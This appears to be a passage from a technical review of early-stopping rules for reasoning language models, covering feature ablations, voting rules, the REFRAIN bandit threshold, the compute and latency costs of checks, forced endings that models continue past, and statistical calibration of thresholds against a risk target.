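### What each group of features adds

Dong and colleagues also removed one group of features at a time. The table shows the resulting change in tokens saved, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of tasks. A negative number means that the group was useful. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice math word problems.

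| Group removed | GSM8K and MATH-500 (Qwen3 models) | AQuA and GPQA (Qwen3 models) | MMLU-Pro (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: saving with all eight features | 37.6% | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Budget | −5.6 | −6.5 | −2.3 |
| Confidence | −9.7 | −4.1 | +3.4 |
| Stability | +0.3 | −9.1 | +0.9 |
| Hesitation words | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The confidence features were the most useful group on free-form mathematics, and the stability features were the most useful on AQuA and GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, removing the confidence features increased the compute saved for all four models, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. Confidence helped on AQuA and GPQA, which are also multiple-choice, so the format can't be the reason. For three of the four models on MMLU-Pro, a classifier that used only the budget features saved about as much compute as one that used all eight features.

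Removing a group of features measures only what that group adds to the others. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3, removing the stability features caused no loss, yet using them alone saved 22.2 percent, slightly more than any other group alone. The confidence and budget features evidently carry much of the same information as the stability features.

The density of hesitation words did badly on both tests. Removing it changed the saving by between −1.3 and +1.8 points over the 15 combinations, and the saving rose more often than it fell. Used alone, it saved 1.0 to 5.4 percent on mathematics with Qwen3 and 6 to 11 percent on MMLU-Pro. Its best result was 13.2 percent on GSM8K with a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where all eight features together saved 8.2 percent. But those traces average 189 tokens and reach fewer than two checkpoints, so the classifier has few chances to stop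 early.

This is good evidence that the overall frequency of "wait" adds almost nothing once the software has provisional answers. It is weaker evidence about hesitation words in general, because the feature covers the whole trace and a count over a recent window might do better. The checkpoints were also at fixed token counts, so the experiment did not test DEER's approach of using hesitation words to choose where to check.

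A logistic regression only adds up weighted features, so it can't learn that a high count of hesitation words means something different before the answer settles than after. Boosted decision trees, which can learn such combinations, saved 22.9 percent on average with the same features, against 22.7 percent for the regression. They did better in nine settings and worse in five. The simple classifier therefore doesn't seem to be what limits the usefulness of hesitation words, although 500 training questions may be too few for the trees to find subtle patterns.

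Weighing several features was clearly better than relying on one. A rule based only on the number of identical answers in a row saved about 12 percent on average, roughly half as much as LearnStop at the same limit on lost answers. In tests with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop's eight features also beat a classifier that read the model's internal activations, saving 25.2 percent on MATH-500 and 26.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14.1 and 18.9 percent for the classifier. That classifier was linear and read a single layer, so a stronger one might close the gap.

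The ablation suggests that the best weights depend on the task. Dong and colleagues trained one classifier per model on questions from all tasks together. In 10 of 15 settings, its saving was within 3 percentage points of that from classifiers trained separately for each task. But with Qwen3-32B, the shared classifier lowered the saving from 19.2 to 2.9 percent on GPQA and raised it from 19.2 to 28.1 percent on MMLU-Pro. A service with mixed traffic can start with a shared classifier but should test it on each kind of question.

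### Letting stopping rules vote

A vote needs no classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that they call exit agreement, in which each existing method says whether it would stop. The model stops when the share of votes for stopping reaches a quorum ρ:

$$\frac{\text{methods that would stop}}{\text{methods that vote}} \ge \rho$$

They tried five groups of voters, drawn from DEER, EntroCut, CoDE-Stop, a variant of DTSR and TERMINATOR, which reads the model's internal activations. They tested each group with quorums of 50, 75 and 100 percent. Votes accumulate, so a vote to stop at token 900 still counts at token 2,500. Voting ends before token 8,192, and if there is no quorum by then, the model's answer after a limit of about 16,000 tokens is used.

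For each model, they kept the combination with the best score on TITE, an efficiency measure. TITE compares the tokens a method needs to reach each level of accuracy with the tokens used by an oracle, which knows the correct answers and always picks the shortest sufficient reasoning length. A method that matched the oracle would score 1. DEER and EntroCut were the best voters for every model. With two voters, a 50 percent quorum lets either one stop the model alone, and a 75 percent quorum requires both to agree. The 75 percent quorum scored best for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google.

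The table gives accuracy on the mathematics and science benchmarks, with the efficiency score in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | EntroCut | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 | 77.3 (0.381) | 77.3 (0.380) | 78.2 (0.337) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 | 74.0 (0.193) | 74.1 (0.207) | 74.7 (0.204) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 | 68.6 (0.223) | 70.0 (0.269) | 69.7 (0.299) |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 72.7 (0.362) | 71.4 (0.382) | 70.6 (0.341) |
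| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4 | 57.3 (0.331) | 57.4 (0.333) | 45.8 (0.406) |

The vote's accuracy was within about 2 points of its voters' on four models, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but always well below that of full reasoning. On Gemma it lost almost 12 points more than either voter alone, yet got a higher efficiency score. The score rewards correct answers that use few tokens, so a rule can score higher by stopping early even if it then misses the hard questions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the voters and quorum by this score, apparently on the same benchmarks, and an operator who cares mainly about accuracy would probably choose differently.

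The Gemma result is still odd, because the stricter quorum should delay stopping until the slower of the two methods would stop. The loss must come from another part of the procedure, perhaps from how it picks the answer to return. On programming problems, the vote was less accurate than DEER alone on four of the five models. With R1-Qwen3-8B, the vote solved 26.6 percent of the problems, while DEER solved 36.5 percent.

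Requiring two methods to agree before stopping helps when they fail on different questions. Suppose each method alone would wrongly stop the model on 10 percent of questions. Requiring agreement would cut that to 1 percent if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 10 percent if they always failed on the same questions. DEER and EntroCut tend to fail on the same questions. In the survey's setup, both check at the words "wait" and "but", and both measure how sure the model is of the next few tokens, so a confident wrong answer usually passes both.

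### REFRAIN: a threshold that adapts

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Enough*, introduce REFRAIN, which looks for steps that reconsider an answer without adding anything new. It needs no labelled questions, and it doesn't ask for a provisional answer until it stops the model. The software splits the trace into steps at blank lines and stops after a step if all of the following hold:

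- An earlier step contains a phrase such as "answer is", so the model has already proposed an answer.
- The new step contains a phrase from a list of reflection cues.
- The new step closely resembles an earlier one. A small sentence encoder turns each step into a vector, and the highest cosine similarity with any earlier step must be at least τ.

The model must then write its answer in a box immediately. The cues cover checking ("let me double check"), changing strategy ("alternatively"), uncertainty ("not sure") and looking back ("recall that"). PUMA's similarity check compares each step only with the one before it.

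In the ages problem, the model might write "So the answer is 109" and then "Wait, let me check: 99 plus 10 is 109". The second step repeats an earlier calculation, so the software would probably stop the model there. If the model had instead proposed 99 and then written "Wait, the question asks for the age in ten years", the second step would add a correction, and the model should continue. But models often begin by restating the question, and the correction could look very similar to that opening restatement. REFRAIN might then stop the model just as it starts to correct its mistake.

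A low τ stops the model sooner, and the right value varies between tasks. REFRAIN chooses among 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm named after slot machines that balances trying each option against using the one that has paid best. It works like this:

1. Before each question, the software picks a threshold. It tries each of the five once before comparing them.
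2. The model reasons until the three conditions hold or the trace ends, and then answers.
3. The software computes a reward, $R = S - 0.2\,L/\bar{L}$. Here *S* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, *L* is the length of the output, and $\bar{L}$ is the average length so far.
4. It stores the reward with the threshold that produced it, keeping only the latest 100 rewards for each threshold.

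An answer with *S* = 0.98 and an average length earns 0.78, and the same answer at half that length earns 0.88. For the next question, the software picks the threshold with the highest value of

$$\bar{R}(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n(\tau)}}$$

where $\bar{R}(\tau)$ is the average stored reward, $n(\tau)$ is the number of stored rewards, and *k* is the number of the question, capped at 500. The second term favours thresholds that the software has rarely tried. At question 50, a threshold with an average reward of 0.80 from 20 trials scores 1.43, while one with 0.70 from only 5 trials scores 1.95, so the software tries the second.

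The software picks the threshold before the model starts on a question, so the choice adapts to the recent stream of questions but not to the difficulty of the current one. It also adapts slowly, because output 20 percent shorter than average raises the reward by only 0.04. On the 198 questions of GPQA, a threshold better by that much would be used for about 45 questions and each of the other four for about 38. Because the reward uses the model's own confidence instead of correct answers, high confidence in wrong answers will push the threshold toward earlier stopping.

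The table gives accuracy with full reasoning and with REFRAIN, with the token reduction in brackets. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.2 → 94.5 (36%) | 91.7 → 94.4 (45%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.4 → 91.2 (39%) | 80.8 → 84.2 (36%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.1 → 84.0 (54%) | 83.0 → 81.7 (44%) |
| GPQA | 53.5 → 60.1 (22%) | 34.9 → 41.9 (33%) |

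Sun and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of 20 to 55 percent with accuracy maintained or improved. The savings look solid, since they were similar when the researchers repeated the Qwen3-8B tests with two other prompts. The accuracy gains look less solid. With those prompts, full reasoning scored 61.1 and 59.6 percent on GPQA, and REFRAIN scored 61.1 and 59.1. The 6.6-point gain in the table therefore comes from a prompt that worked badly for full reasoning.

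Answer matching probably explains some of the other gains. One of the printed successes asks for a product in base 8, and the expected answer is 52 with a subscript 8. Full reasoning returned 52 without the subscript, which the strict text comparison marked wrong. REFRAIN stopped the model while its answer still had the subscript. The comparison with DEER is also doubtful, because DEER scored only 51.2 percent on MATH-500 in these tests, while two other teams measured more than 94 percent with the slightly larger Qwen3-14B.

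In further tests on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, removing any one category of cues lowered accuracy by at most one point, or five problems, and adding more cues raised it by at most 0.4 points, so the exact list is not important. The choice of similarity measure had more effect on the saving. Two sentence encoders cut tokens by 37 to 39 percent, while two measures based on shared words, which miss repetition in new wording, cut them by about 27 percent. Picking a threshold at random for each question gave 88.4 percent accuracy and used slightly more tokens than the bandit, which reached 91.2 percent. The gap is 14 problems in what looks like a single run, so the bandit may help, but a comparison with a fixed threshold of about 0.70 would be useful.

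Sun and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule that stops at random, with a probability that grows by 0.2 percentage points per step. Its accuracy was 68.6 percent, which rose to 83.2 percent, with 23 percent more tokens, when the rule could stop only at steps with a cue. Some of that gain comes from the longer reasoning, but the result suggests that hesitation words can mark better places to stop, even though their density hardly helped LearnStop.

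REFRAIN's failures resemble those of confidence rules. On a geometry problem whose answer is 28°, REFRAIN stopped the model at an intermediate value of 62° and returned that. With full reasoning, the model applied the remaining condition and corrected the value to 28°. The researchers suggest adding a minimum reasoning length or an explicit check of the final answer, which would use some of the tokens that REFRAIN saves by not asking for provisional answers.

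## Counting the full cost of checking and stopping

A stopping rule saves compute only if the reasoning it cuts off would have used more compute than its checks and any reasoning that continues after the stop combined.

### Pricing a rule

Dong and colleagues express every cost in output tokens. The cost of a question is the reasoning written up to the stop, plus the tokens of all provisional answers, plus a charge for text that the software has to send again. For a rule that checks at points 0 to *j* and stops at the last one, this gives

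$$c = B_j + \sum_{k \le j} \ell_k + p\left[\sum_{k \le j}(P + B_k) + \sum_{k < j}(P + B_k)\right]$$

Here $B_k$ is the number of reasoning tokens at checkpoint *k*, $\ell_k$ is the length of the provisional answer there, and *P* is the length of the question. The price of a re-sent token, as a fraction of the price of an output token, is *p*. The bracket has two sums because a failed check sends the text twice, once to request the provisional answer and once to resume the reasoning. The last check sends it only once because the reasoning does not resume. With a fixed limit of *B* tokens there is only one check, so the total cost is $B + \ell + p(P + B)$.

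Not counting re-sent text, a 512-token limit uses 517 tokens in the ages problem, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning. A rule that checks at every checkpoint and stops at token 768 uses 768 + 28 = 796 tokens. The table adds the re-sent text, assuming a 50-token question.

| Policy | p = 0 | p = 0.025 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 512 tokens | 517 | 531 | 658 |
| Six checks, stop at token 768 | 796 | 893 | 1,766 |
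| Seven checks, no stop | about 1,100 | about 1,270 | about 2,810 |
| Full reasoning | 1,065 | 1,065 | 1,065 |

Stopping at token 768 saves a quarter of the cost when re-sent text is free, but costs 66 percent more than full reasoning when re-sent text is charged at the highest price. A rule that keeps checking and never stops costs even more. The 512-token limit looks good here only because the correct answer happens to appear at token 512.

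Frequent checks get expensive quickly on long traces because each one re-sends everything written so far. Checking a 5,000-token trace every 128 tokens without ever stopping re-sends about 200,000 tokens. If a re-sent token is priced at 0.025 times a generated token, these checks cost as much as generating the trace. Dong and colleagues space their checkpoints further apart as the trace grows, which would re-send fewer than 28,000 tokens on the same trace.

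### What re-sent text costs

The price *p* depends on the server. Dong and colleagues use three levels:

- **0:** The server keeps its key-value cache, the intermediate results it has already computed for the text so far, and starts each check from there.
- **0.025:** The provider stores the text and charges a reduced price for reading it again. This figure assumes that input costs a quarter as much as output, and stored input a tenth of that.
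- **0.25:** The provider stores nothing and charges the full input price each time.

Actual prices can be higher. Output from qwen4-max costs three times as much as input, so without caching, a re-sent token would cost 0.33 times as much as an output token.

LearnStop, the classifier with eight features, is sensitive to the overhead of each check because it checks up to 14 times. With Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems, it saved 50.6 percent at an overhead of 0 and 44.5 percent at 0.025. At 0.25 it saved nothing, because every threshold strict enough to keep lost answers within the limit used more compute than full reasoning.

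The *break-even price* is the price at which LearnStop stops saving more than a fixed token limit held to the same risk target. With 14 checkpoints, it is between 0.026 and 0.079 on mathematics with the two Qwen3 models. The price of stored text, 0.025, is just below this range, so frequent checks save barely more than the fixed limit on MATH-500. The full input price is far above the range.

Using fewer checkpoints raises the break-even price. A dash in the table means LearnStop saved less than the fixed limit even when re-sent text was free.

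| Benchmark and model | 14 checkpoints | 7 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.043 | 0.078 | – | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 0.079 | 0.13 | 0.34 | – |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.22 |

But fewer checkpoints give the model fewer chances to stop. At a price of 0, the saving for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K fell from 50.6 percent with 14 checkpoints to 23.7 percent with two. The dashes follow no clear pattern, so an operator should test several schedules on the service's own questions. When Dong and colleagues let their procedure choose among the four schedules, it saved 1.3 to 2.6 points less on mathematics with Qwen3 at a price of 0 than always using 14 checkpoints did.

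A rule that reads the model's internal activations avoids most of this overhead, because the model has to produce an answer only when it stops. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, such a classifier saved 9.5 percent when the compute used for checking was weighted at 0.25, while LearnStop saved nothing. When that compute was weighted at 0, the classifier saved much less than LearnStop.

### Counting the tokens of answers

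The number of tokens a check uses also depends on where the provisional answer ends. In Dong and colleagues' tests, checks that stopped at the first line break took between 4 and 11 tokens on average. Without that stop, some models went on to explain their answer, and Qwen3-8B wrote 38 tokens per check on GSM8K instead of 6. The table shows the tokens saved in that setting under three ways of accounting for the checks.

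| Tokens charged per check | Fixed limit | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first line break | 34.1% | 45.7% |
| Up to the model's own end, at most 48 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Always 48 | 33.1% | 23.8% |

LearnStop is well ahead of the fixed limit in the first row and well behind it in the other two, although the reasoning is the same in all three. A trace on this benchmark reaches about seven checkpoints, so counting a flat 48 tokens for every check adds more than 300 tokens to traces that average 1,459. The fixed limit makes only one check, so its result hardly changes. Qwen3-32B usually ends its answer by itself, so LearnStop still saved 46.9 percent without the line-break stop. An operator should stop each check at the first line break, and a fair comparison should count the tokens the model actually writes.

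A check can end at the first line if the answer is a number or letter, but not if it is a program. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first 20 tokens of two solutions are imports and function declarations, and the token probabilities vary only further down, so they lengthened checks on code from 20 to 100 tokens. At that length, checking at each of 30 hesitation words in a trace adds 3,000 tokens. They left methods that compare complete answers out of their main comparison on code because of the compute required.

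Long checks can use up nearly all the saving. Min and colleagues found that DEER cut the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by only 1.6 percent on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. Long answers are a problem outside programming too. Dong and colleagues found that 24 percent of their checks hit the 48-token cap on two tasks that included sorting lists of words.

Writing the response after the reasoning also takes compute. Dong and colleagues normally compare a short answer after the shortened trace with one after the full trace. When they compared LearnStop with the model's complete response instead, the method's saving for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 rose from 25.2 to 34.5 percent. Part of that gain comes from not writing out the solution for the user. A service whose users need the written solution must still generate it after an early stop, so it should not count this part as saved.

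### Response times

Dong and colleagues tested whether saving tokens also reduces response time. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a common serving program, on one H100 GPU with 16 requests at a time. Each check reused the cached reasoning of its own request. The table gives the mean response time relative to full reasoning, then the median and 90th percentile in seconds, for 167 questions per benchmark.

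| Policy | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 1.00; 40 s; 119 s | 1.00; 31 s; 139 s |
| Fixed limit | 0.93; 41 s; 117 s | 0.60; 32 s; 48 s |
| LearnStop, 14 checkpoints | 0.80; 31 s; 86 s | 0.65; 21 s; 63 s |

Every policy took 0.98 to 1.01 times as long per generated token as full reasoning, even though LearnStop made eight to ten checks per question, so the mean wait fell along with the token count. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit barely changed the median wait because it shortens only long traces, but it reduced the wait for the slowest responses the most. LearnStop also reduced the wait for typical requests.

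Dong and colleagues then switched the cache off, so the server had to process the trace again for every check and every resumption. Even then, LearnStop took 4 percent more time per token than full reasoning on MATH-500 and 2 percent more on MMLU-Pro, because a processor processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. A high price for re-sent text therefore matters mainly to API customers. On an operator's own server, re-sent text adds little to the wait, at least for a small model with about ten checks per question.

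Measurements of DEER's speed disagree. According to Dong and colleagues, the DEER team measured 27.9 to 40.1 percent lower latency on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, using the Hugging Face transformers library. Min and colleagues found DEER slower than full reasoning on the two distilled models they timed, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and attribute this to its repeated trial answers. Their own method, PUMA, was 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as full reasoning on the same models. PUMA's checks took 0.2 to 0.57 seconds per question, and the small model that detects repetition took about 1 percent of the total time or less.

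Part of the conflict probably comes from the choice of questions. In Min and colleagues' tests, DEER cut the 7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 39.6 percent on MATH-500 but used 17.4 percent more than full reasoning on GPQA. Their average covers five benchmarks, most of them hard, while the DEER team timed two on which the method does well. But the choice of questions alone can't explain a slowdown, because DEER still generated about 14 percent fewer tokens when the five benchmarks are weighted equally.

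The rest is probably overhead from the checks. DEER checks at every hesitation word, and a long trace can contain dozens, so the 4 percent that Dong and colleagues measured with about ten checks may not apply here. The serving software may also queue each check as a new request, whereas a program that generates one answer at a time has no queue. Nobody seems to have run DEER in both setups, so these explanations are guesses.

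Running the checks in parallel would reduce the overhead. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues warned that trial answers add latency, especially on code, and proposed generating the trial answer in parallel with the continued reasoning, in one sequence. A special attention mask keeps the two branches apart, and the software then deletes the branch it doesn't need from the cache.

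Nguyen and colleagues count generated tokens and assume ideal reuse of the cache, so their survey estimates how much compute a rule uses on a very good server. An operator who cares about waiting times should measure them on the server that will run the rule.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced ending

Nguyen and colleagues searched for words that suggest a model kept reasoning after it was forced to stop. Such words appeared after nearly half of the earliest forced endings for Qwen3.5-4B, about 20 percent for Gemma 4 E4B, and almost none for gpt-oss-20b. Gemma's rate fell toward zero at later stops, but Qwen's stayed high and rose again near the end of the trace, so waiting longer does not reliably solve the problem.

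*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for a second end-of-thinking marker that the model writes itself, which is a stricter sign of continued reasoning than a word search. The paper calls this *spurious termination*. The table shows how often it happened, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics and science.

| Model | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
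| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ greatly, so size alone does not explain the problem, and training may matter too. The low figure for Qwen3-14B is consistent with the high one for Qwen3.5-4B, because these are different models and a model can keep reasoning without writing a second marker.

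Responses with a second marker were usually more than twice as long as those without one, and more than ten times as long for QwQ-32B with Dynasor. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model with DEER on AIME, responses with a second marker had a median of 4,674 tokens before that marker, including 22 uses of "Wait", and 463 after it.

In this model, Koh and colleagues found second markers only after forced endings. A fixed token limit can also cause them, since it uses the same forced ending. On MATH-500, the rate of second markers was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and reached about 40 percent when it removed more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker also tended to be longer when the stop had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). The model seems to be doing part of the reasoning that the stop was meant to avoid.

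The researchers suspected that the model pays too little attention to a marker it did not write itself. To test this, they added a constant α to the attention score of the inserted marker whenever the model wrote a token of its response:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha$$

Here $s_{i,I}$ is the score that the token at position *i* gives to the marker at position *I*, before the model converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. If the marker had a weight of 1 percent, an α of 2 would raise it to about 7 percent. Positive values of α made second markers rarer and responses shorter, while negative values often did the opposite. Adding α to the scores of other tokens, such as the one just before the marker, did not have the same effect.

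The next table shows what the fix did for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model with DEER, on the questions where a second marker had appeared.

| Benchmark | Affected questions | Accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1 → 68.2 | 1,042 → 442 |
| MATH-500 | 99 | 91.9 → 79.8 | 1,678 → 777 |
| GPQA | 18 | 77.8 → 72.2 | 1,489 → 783 |
| AIME | 8 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 5,668 → 1,353 |

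The responses became much shorter, but the model lost 12 correct answers on MATH-500 and seven on GSM8K. Some of the continued reasoning was therefore useful, probably because DEER had stopped the model too early. On the other questions, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on both benchmarks, so overall accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 87.5 percent. The fix reduces the compute used when the model is stopped, but it can't make up for stopping too early.

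An operator can also limit the compute used by capping the response length, as Nguyen and colleagues did at 2,048 tokens. LearnStop avoids the problem by returning the short provisional answer itself, although some models answer less accurately that way.

### What access each method needs

A method is usable only if the server exposes the signals it relies on. The table groups the main methods by those signals.

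| Methods | What they use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token limit | Length of the trace | A forced ending |
| Statistical Early Stopping | Words in the trace | The raw trace and a forced ending |
| Answer Consistency, Dynasor, ES-CoT | Provisional answers | The same, and a way to continue a copy of the trace |
| DEER, CoDE-Stop, EntroCut, PUMA, LearnStop | Probabilities in a short trial answer | The same, and token probabilities |
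| Path deviation monitoring, ThinkBrake | Probabilities of the next reasoning token | Token probabilities throughout the trace and a forced ending |
| Thought Calibration, TERMINATOR | Internal activations | The running model itself |

The attention fix also needs the running model, because it changes the calculation inside every layer. Methods that use entropy can work without the full list of probabilities. Dong and colleagues calculated entropy from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which vLLM returns.

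Methods that read or continue the reasoning trace can't run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, which hide it. An operator who rents an open-weight model through an API should check the provider's current documentation for whether the API returns the raw trace, can continue from a partial one, and returns token probabilities. If the API can't continue from a partial trace, even Qwen's two-call version of a fixed limit won't work. Only the methods in the first three rows of the table are usable without token probabilities.

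## Setting a threshold that limits lost answers

Every stopping rule has a threshold that sets how early it stops the model, such as a confidence of 0.95, ten identical answers, or a limit of 512 tokens. An operator can't tell from the threshold alone how many correct answers the service will lose. To calibrate the rule, the operator first chooses a *risk target*, the largest share of all questions that may become lost answers, and then uses questions with known answers to find the thresholds that keep losses within that target.

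### What the risk target limits

Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of all questions that become lost answers under a stopping rule with threshold λ. Dong and colleagues require $R(\lambda) \le \alpha$, where α is the risk target. The drop in accuracy is $R(\lambda)$ minus the share of rescued answers, so with a target of 5 percent, accuracy can fall by at most 5 points. In their tests with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, LearnStop lost 3.6 percent of answers and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA, a fixed limit lost 1.0 percent, but accuracy rose from 63.0 to 63.7 percent because it rescued more answers than it lost.

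The target limits lost answers as a share of all questions, so on harder tasks it lets a model lose a larger share of its correct answers. At a 5 percent target, a model that solves 96 percent of the questions may lose about one in 19 of its correct answers, and a model that solves 62 percent may lose about one in 12.

Limiting wrong answers instead of lost ones would not work, because full reasoning also gives wrong answers. If a model gets 38 percent of questions wrong with full reasoning, no threshold can bring its error rate down to 5 percent. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a version of this problem with a classifier trained to predict whether the model's current answer was correct. It was overconfident because the test included problems that the model could not solve. A second classifier, trained to predict whether the current answer matched the one after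 full reasoning, generally stayed within the chosen error rates.

Comparing early answers with those of full reasoning also requires no answer key. An answer can be lost only if it changes, so the share of changed answers is never smaller than the share of lost ones. An operator without correct answers can therefore calibrate on changed answers and still meet the risk target. This saves less compute because rescued answers and changes from one wrong answer to another count against the target too. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason for comparing with full reasoning, which is that shortened reasoning is meant to reproduce the full model with less compute, while correcting the full model's errors is a job for training.

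### Learn-then-Test

A threshold that loses 10 of 200 sample answers, or 5 percent, may well lose 6 or 7 percent of later ones. The risk is greater if an operator tries many thresholds on those 200 questions and deploys the one that uses the least compute while losing at most 10 answers, because this favours thresholds that happened to lose few answers in the sample.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that a candidate is unsafe, and the candidate passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. Dong and colleagues apply the method to early stopping like this:

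1. The operator lists the candidates from the most cautious to the most aggressive, before looking at any calibration results. Long limits come before short ones, and high thresholds before low ones.
2. The model reasons to the end on *n* questions with known answers that played no part in training the rule. The software records provisional answers along the way and counts from these records how many answers, *k*, each candidate would lose.
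3. For each candidate, the software computes a p-value, the probability of at most *k* losses if the true share were exactly α:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

4. The software goes through the list in order. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ, the error level. The testing ends at the first failure.
5. The operator deploys the candidate with the lowest average cost among those that passed, counting its checks. Full reasoning is always available as a fallback, since it loses nothing.

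Suppose an operator tests five fixed token limits on 200 questions, with the risk target and the error level both set at 5 percent. The counts are invented, but the p-values follow from the formula.

| Token limit | 4,096 | 3,072 | 2,048 | 1,536 | 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost answers out of 200 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| p-value | 0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Not tested |

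The operator deploys the limit of 2,048 tokens. The limit of 1,280 would also have had a p-value below 0.05, but testing had already stopped at the first failure. This stopping rule allows every test to use the full 5 percent significance level, because an unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. The operator may then choose any candidate that passed, even using the same 200 questions to decide.

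The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of candidate thresholds. Dong and colleagues use 101 thresholds for LearnStop, so each p-value would have to be at most 0.0005. On 200 questions, that allows one lost answer instead of four. In their tests, this correction reduced LearnStop's average saving from 22.7 to 13.8 percent.

The result is a guarantee that, with 95 percent confidence, the deployed rule loses at most 5 percent of the answers on questions like those in the calibration set. When Dong and colleagues tested their rules on questions they had held back, the loss exceeded 5 percent in 3.6 percent of the cases, which is within the 5 percent of cases that the guarantee allows. The guarantee limits the average loss, so users can't use it to judge a particular answer, and a lost answer looks like any other to them.

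### How many questions calibration needs

A rule that loses no answers in calibration still needs at least 59 questions to pass. If the true share of lost answers were 5 percent, the chance of no losses in *n* questions would be $0.95^n$. This is 0.0511 with 58 questions and first falls below 0.05 with 59, at 0.0485.

The minimum number of questions rises when an operator tests several families of rules, such as fixed limits and LearnStop thresholds. Each family has its own ordered list of rules, and the families split the error level. With two families, each gets 2.5 percent, and a rule that loses no answers needs 72 questions. With five families, for instance when the operator also compares four checkpoint schedules, such a rule needs 90.

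More questions leave room for some losses. The table gives the largest number of lost answers with which a rule still passes.

| Calibration questions | One family | Two families |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | No rule can pass |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | 3 |
| 500 | 16 | 15 |

With 200 calibration questions, a rule can lose at most 2 percent in the sample to pass a test for 5 percent, so many good rules fail by chance. A rule that truly loses 3 percent would pass only 28 percent of the time with 200 questions, but about two thirds of the time with 500. Small calibration sets therefore force the operator to deploy a more cautious rule, though they don't weaken the guarantee. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, LearnStop saved 16.7 percent when calibrated on 150 questions and 26.6 percent when calibrated on 350.

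The choice of test matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the measured share of lost answers. With this margin, even a rule that loses no answers in the sample needs 600 questions to meet a 5 percent target, compared with 59 under the binomial test. When Dong and colleagues replaced the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, LearnStop's average saving fell to 0.9 percent.

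### Thresholds fixed by hand

Most published methods come with a fixed threshold, such as DEER's 0.95, but a threshold that is safe on one task can be unsafe on another. When Hosseini and colleagues ran DEER on Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell by half a point on MATH-500 and by 9 points on GPQA. Stopping early therefore lost the correct answer on at least 9 percent of GPQA questions.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, found that different stopping signals need very different thresholds to reach the same risk, so a threshold that works for one signal is little help in choosing one for another. A threshold corresponds directly to accuracy only if the signal is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 95 percent of the time. This rarely holds, because reasoning models are overconfident.

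Choosing a threshold from sample questions, with no safety margin, is better than guessing but unreliable. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 AIME problems at random, chose a threshold for Qwen3-8B on them, and measured the risk on the rest. The risk was close to the target on average but exceeded it in many runs. An operator calibrates only once, so their threshold may be one that exceeds the target.

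### Conformal Thinking: a second threshold for giving up

Like CoDE-Stop, Conformal Thinking can stop unproductive traces. It stops the model when the model is confident enough to answer, or when its confidence is below the minimum for that point in the trace. In the second case, the model gives up on the question.

The lower threshold rises as the model writes, so the model has to become more confident to be allowed to continue:

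$$\lambda_-(t) = l + \frac{u - l}{1 + e^{-c(\omega_t - sB)}}$$

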